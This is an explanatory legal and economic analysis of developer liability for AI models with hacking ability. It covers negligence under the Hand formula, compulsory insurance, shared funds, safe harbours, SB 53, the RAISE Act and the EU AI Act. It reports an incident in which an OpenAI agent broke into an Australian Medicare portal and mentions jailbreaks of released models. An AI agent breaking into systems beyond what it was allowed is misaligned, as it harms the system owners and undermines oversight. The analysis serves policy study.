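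Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard a week after that. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or passwords.

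Victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about, so these claims depend partly on the developer disclosing it. A claim also might not be worth much. In the Medicare case, OpenAI admitted what its agent had done, which removes most of the problem of proof, but the known harm is mainly officials' time.

The Australian government's response has been political so far. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

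In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) adds that the government will look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. For such offences, prosecutors typically don't have to prove that managers intended the crime, and the company can defend itself by showing it had proper precautions in place. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It hopes to pass AI safety legislation in 2027.

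By early December, nobody had reported a fine or a payment to a victim over any of these break-ins by OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents.

### What the AI safety laws would add

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act regulate the most advanced models directly, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The two state laws cover catastrophic risks, and the AI Act covers what it calls systemic risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks.

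| Law | Main duties for developers | Largest fine | Compensation for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks before release, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
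| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave the New York figures when she signed the act in December 2025. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, points out that SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a model with catastrophic risks, and calls the law's fine "hardly a major disincentive". A single fine of $1 million is one sixtieth of the pump maker's loss.

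The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could owe $1.5 billion. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to complete a full risk assessment and to put a model on the European market only if they judge the risk acceptable. CMS is unsure, however, whether the act covers a model that Europeans can't use but that somebody outside Europe uses to hack European systems.

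All these fines go to governments, and none of the three laws gives a hacked company a right to damages. A victim might still use a developer's violation as evidence of carelessness. If a developer published a safety framework and then ignored it, the pump maker's lawyers would show the framework to the jury. But this evidence would only help with the second premise of the claim.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares lawsuits with two alternatives that legislators could adopt. The first is to protect developers from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their models. That might prevent some attacks, but it would leave hacked companies with even less recourse than they have now. The second is a fund that pays victims regardless of fault. It could cover the pump maker's idle weeks, and even the builders' delays, if its rules allowed claims for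 pure economic loss.

A fund limited to harm from AI would still have to decide whether the attackers used AI, which is hard to establish when they ran an open-weight model on their own computers. A fund for all cyberattacks would avoid that problem but have to cover far larger losses. Ramakrishnan doubts that a public compensation scheme should be limited to AI, because victims of other accidents need the money just as much.

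## Release or restriction as a question of reasonable care

The pump maker could easily argue that the developer was careless, because it had ignored a jailbreak it knew about. If the developer had instead fixed every jailbreak it could find before selling the model to everyone, the pump maker would have to argue that a careful company wouldn't have sold the model to the public at all.

American lawyers often approach such questions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had drifted off and sunk in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand found that the owner shared the blame for leaving nobody on board. Under the Hand formula, it is careless to leave out a precaution if

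cost of the precaution < expected loss that it would prevent

Suppose sprinklers cost a factory $50,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 million fire from 2% to 1%. They prevent $100,000 of expected loss a year, so an owner who goes without them is careless.

### One model at $1 billion and at $70 billion

Suppose a developer is choosing between public access and trusted access for the next year. Under trusted access, the developer gives up $4 billion in profit, ordinary users lose $6 billion in benefits beyond what they would have paid, and defenders who don't get access suffer $5 billion in losses that they would have prevented with the model. The precaution of restricting access therefore costs $15 billion.

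In Anterola and colleagues' estimates, trusted access leaves about 0.5% of the damage that attackers would do under public access. If public access would lead to $1 billion in damage, restricting the model costs $15 billion and prevents $995 million of it, so a careful developer can release the model. If the damage would be $70 billion, close to their main estimate, restriction prevents almost all of it for the same cost, so releasing the model is careless.

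A middle option is public access with safety filters. Suppose filters cost $2 billion a year in lost sales and blocked legitimate work, and leave 58% of the damage, as in the same estimates. The table adds the cost of each precaution to the damage that remains.

| Damage under unfiltered public access | Total cost, no filters | Total cost, filters | Total cost, trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $2.6 billion | $15.0 billion |
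| $20 billion | $20 billion | $13.6 billion | $15.1 billion |
| $70 billion | $70 billion | $42.6 billion | $15.4 billion |

Filters are the cheapest choice when the damage would be between about $5 billion and $23 billion. The formula must be applied to one extra precaution at a time. In the $20 billion row, a plaintiff who compared only the first and last options would conclude that the developer had to restrict the model, but moving from filters to trusted access costs another $13 billion and prevents only $11.5 billion of damage.

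The damage in the table should be marginal damage, which shrinks as rivals catch up, so a release that would be careless in April may be reasonable by October. The defenders' $5 billion should count only once, either as a cost of restriction or as a deduction from the damage. Some of the developer's lost profit isn't a loss to society, because the customers it turns away will pay a rival instead.

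The type of damage could matter even more. If a court counted only losses that negligence law compensates, and those were a tenth of the $70 billion, the total would be $7 billion and filters would be enough.

California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells juries to decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted. They don't work through tables like this one. Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts in practice mostly compare a company's behaviour with its industry's best practices. That is understandable here, because estimates of the damage from the same release range from about $550 million to well over $100 billion, depending on which published assumptions are used. The formula is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release or restrict a model, because the developer at least knows its own costs.

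### Who earns the profit and who bears the loss

In the $70 billion case, public access earns the developer an extra $4 billion, while other people gain $11 billion and lose $70 billion. The developer's profit from public access depends only on the $4 billion and whatever it expects to pay in damages. Release is therefore profitable unless the developer expects to pay for about 6% or more of the losses ($4 billion ÷ $70 billion), and the obstacles to suing make even that share seem unlikely. Economists call a loss that falls on strangers in this way an external cost.

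A developer that restricts its model alone loses customers to rivals and may prevent little damage. CMS expects shareholders and competitors to make it hard for companies to hold a model back. Senior employees of several leading developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a July statement, quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

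Yet Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview, and a developer has several selfish reasons to do so. One is its reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that companies fear the bad publicity from a lawsuit more than the damages. A disaster could also turn the public against every AI company, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did with nuclear power, although this gives each company a reason to hope that the others will be careful. A developer also faces government action beyond fines, such as the export order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers in June.

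Some of the strangers an attack could harm are also the developer's customers. A developer that sells to banks and software companies would lose business if attackers used its model to shut them down. Lawsuits are expensive to defend even when they fail, and they can expose embarrassing internal messages. Restriction may also help sales. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that some analysts dismissed cautious releases like Anthropic's as marketing.

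The people who run a developer may simply not want to cause harm, but it would be unwise to rely on that. Selfish reasons to avoid harm are strongest for a large company with a well-known name and business customers, and much weaker for a small developer that publishes its weights for free and has no commercial ties to the victims.

### What a developer's warnings prove

Forrest, a former federal judge, described Mythos Preview as too powerful for public release. Suppose a developer says this about its own model in April, sells it to the public in June, and criminals use it to attack the pump maker in July.

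The April statement would be strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that courts now tend to excuse a defendant for a stranger's crime only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it. They think AI companies' own acknowledgements of misuse make foreseeability easier to show, but warn that judges use the concept flexibly.

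The statement is weaker evidence of carelessness. The developer will reply that the model had no safeguards in April but did in June, so the jury has to decide whether those safeguards were good enough. If the developer released the model unchanged, the statement is very damaging and could justify punitive damages, which courts can award when a company knowingly disregards a serious risk. But it doesn't show that the criminals used this model rather than another.

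Once one developer has given a warning, a rival that publishes the weights of an equally capable model in August can hardly argue that nobody knew such models were dangerous. The pump maker would still need evidence that the rival's model was as capable as the first.

Developers have a reason to say less about their models' risks, because plaintiffs may use those statements against them. California's safety law limits that option for the largest developers, which have to publish their safety frameworks. Developers have less reason to delay withdrawing a model after an attack, because courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a precaution taken after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness. That rule doesn't protect statements the developer made before the attack.

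### Whether one restriction sets a standard for others

Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. A single company's decision isn't a custom, but it can still matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Only one tug line supplied its boats with radios at the time. Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

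A radio was cheap, though, while withholding an AI model may cost billions, so Anthropic's restriction in April was weak evidence of what every developer owed the public. The arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI both use now, with filters for the public and looser access for vetted defenders, is better evidence. It costs less than full restriction, and two leading companies have shown that it is practical.

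An open-weight developer would probably argue that its peers are other open-weight developers, who all publish their models. The same appeal to industry custom failed in *The T.J. Hooper*. The developer would have a better defence if it could show that its model added little to what attackers already had.

### Failing to help and causing harm

Restricting the model also carries legal risks. Suppose criminals break into a regional hospital through a flaw in its booking system. The restricted model would have found the flaw, but the hospital wasn't among the organisations that got access.

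The hospital would almost certainly lose a suit against the developer. American law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger, even when the rescue would be easy. The developer didn't write the booking system and gave the criminals nothing. If the criminals had used its model in the attack, the developer's own act would have contributed to the harm, and the question of reasonable care would at least arise.

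The main exception is for someone who starts to help. If the developer promises to check the hospital's software but checks it carelessly, and the hospital cancels its own checks because of the promise, the developer may have to pay.

So no court will make the developer pay for the $5 billion of losses that other defenders could have prevented, although the Hand formula includes them. A developer will restrict its model too much if it thinks only about lawsuits and too little if it thinks only about profit. These errors partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out fully. Nolan quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who was struck by how much depends on a few private companies that don't answer to the public.

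A developer that searches for flaws also ends up with a list of them, most of which are unpatched at first. If criminals independently discover one of these flaws, the developer normally isn't liable for having kept quiet, since it didn't create the danger and a public warning would have helped other attackers. The victims would have a much better case if the developer's careless storage had allowed a thief to copy the list.

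The model itself could also leak, as the tools behind WannaCry and NotPetya did. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should take the risk of stolen weights as seriously as the risk of deliberate release.

Suppose an extra $200 million of security would cut the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%. If the thieves published the weights, the damage could reach the $135.8 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues estimate for open weights. The security would then prevent about $1.36 billion of expected loss, and going without it would be careless. If a foreign state stole the weights, kept them to itself and did a tenth of that damage, the security would prevent only $136 million, less than it costs. A developer that has called its model too dangerous for the public will struggle to persuade a jury that it expected the milder case.

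### The subscribers' lawsuit

A company can usually restrict its own product without breaking competition law, but agreeing with its rivals to do so may break it. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

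Most of the alleged coordination happened on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded publicly that day, and the plaintiffs say they agreed. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept in their complaint that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

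The plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement, and public replies to an essay are fairly weak evidence of one because rivals can reach the same opinion separately. They also sued within a week, before any slowdown could have made much difference to a subscription.

But the companies can't assume safety is a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it thought cheap engineering would be dangerous. Courts are usually more lenient towards shared technical standards, such as a common test for hacking ability.

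The suit is about the pace of development, but subscribers could make the same complaint if the companies agreed to keep models with strong hacking ability from the public. Competition law therefore hinders one solution to the external cost. Each developer can legally restrict its own model, which is expensive, while a joint restriction would cost each of them less but might be illegal. In his essay, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions, and Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for an exemption or for regulation. A law requiring the restriction would avoid the problem, but Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

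### Developers that can't pay

Even if courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, a developer couldn't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to victims | Developer's cost if always liable |
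|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The last column adds the cost of the programme to the expected loss, which is $5 billion multiplied by the chance of losing it. Under the Hand formula, the comprehensive programme is clearly required, because moving up from the advanced one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected loss. But a developer that is liable for every catastrophe, whether or not it was careful, would choose the basic programme.

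Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better here because a careful developer can avoid liability altogether, but whether this helps depends on which programme a court would accept as reasonable care. If the advanced programme is enough, the developer pays $50 million and owes nothing, which is better than an expected cost of $60 million. If only the comprehensive programme is enough, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million, so it would choose the basic programme and risk being held liable.

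### Compulsory insurance

Requiring insurance would put more money at stake. If an insurer had to pay up to $20 billion and priced the risk correctly, the advanced programme would become the cheapest choice for this developer. If the insurer had to pay up to $40 billion, the comprehensive programme would be the cheapest. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company.

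In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes that developers should need insurance to train or release a model, and that the amount of cover required should rise with the model's dangerous abilities. The advantage is that an insurer, with money at stake but no share in the profit from release, would review the decision beforehand. It could charge far more to cover open weights than trusted access, and a developer that chose open weights would pay the higher premium before anyone suffered a loss.

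Trout warns that a law would achieve very little if it required every AI company to carry about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to carry $2 billion or more for named catastrophes, and would ban them from insuring themselves this way. Insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for smaller amounts of cover. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which a large developer could afford. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund the study.

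The main objection is that insurers have almost no claims or court decisions to base a price on. Trout expects few insurers to offer more than $500 million in coverage voluntarily, so the government might have to push developers to form their own mutual insurer or make insurance companies share the risk. Liability insurance also covers only what the developer legally owes, and the rule on pure economic loss could reduce that to very little.

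A small open-weight developer might find no insurer, because it can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Compulsory insurance would then effectively ban it from publishing dangerous weights. Supporters of compulsory insurance may welcome that, but the requirement wouldn't stop a foreign developer with no assets in the country.

### A liability cap and a shared fund

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear reactor operator buys private insurance for a first layer of losses. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a second layer, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The two layers now come to about $16 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the industry's liability as capped at the most insurance it can get.

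Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar arrangement for AI. The developer alone would be liable for a defined kind of catastrophe, whether or not it was careless, and its liability would be capped.

Suppose five large developers each carry $2 billion of insurance and promise another $10 billion if any member's model causes a catastrophe. After a $150 billion worm, victims would receive $52 billion, several times as much as a single small developer could pay. The members would also have a reason to watch each other. With the costs in the table above, a member with $12 billion at stake would choose the advanced programme, but the group would save money if that member adopted the comprehensive one. Nuclear operators put pressure on each other. Trout describes how their joint safety body once forced out a utility's top executives by showing the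 board and the regulator its unheeded warnings to the utility.

Critics usually object that a cap makes companies careless. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a higher legal cap makes things no worse. This reply works for small companies, but not for a developer with hundreds of billions in assets, which would owe far more than $12 billion without the cap. The worm's victims, or taxpayers, would also still bear $98 billion.

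The nuclear comparison is weakest on what triggers a payment. A reactor accident happens at a known place with a known owner. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and 10,000 separate break-ins might not count as one. If attackers use open weights, investigators may never learn whether the model came from a member of the fund. The fund would then either refuse to pay or risk charging its members for an outsider's model. The monitoring also requires rivals to cooperate, so the law creating the fund would have to address competition law.

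### Safe harbours and punitive damages

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists safe harbours among six tools that a panel of specialists proposed. For a hacking model, the condition might be that independent auditors test the safeguards before release and regularly afterwards. The best argument for this is that it would reward developers for looking for problems, whereas at present a bad test result mostly helps the people suing them.

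The main objection is that a new jailbreak can make an audit outdated in a day, while the developer's protection from liability continues. Victims would then have no claim even though the safeguards had failed. Courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, and van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislators to be careful about changing that. Under a milder version, courts would presume that an audited developer took reasonable care, but victims could prove otherwise.

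Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, its developer could qualify for protection from lawsuits only if the test showed that the model itself was too weak to add much danger. A developer with few assets would gain little from this protection, because it couldn't pay a large judgment anyway.

The punitive damages Weil proposes would make a developer pay for an uninsurable risk before any catastrophe, which no other remedy here would do without a huge fund. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that the proposal works only if small incidents come before large ones. Small hacking incidents probably would come first, since a model that can help build a worm can also help with ordinary break-ins.

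Weil also worries that developers might prevent small incidents without reducing the large risk. For example, a developer could block common ransomware requests but leave a skilled group free to work on an exploit for a worm. Weil would therefore reduce the extra payment when precautions against the small harm do little to prevent the large one. A jury would find it very hard to judge how much the precautions overlap, and current law allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct.

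The payment also has to be collectable. In the previous section's example it was $1.4 billion, and a small developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid enough to reflect the full risk. A developer that publishes its weights might never face the first case, because the victim of an ordinary break-in usually couldn't show which model the attackers had used.
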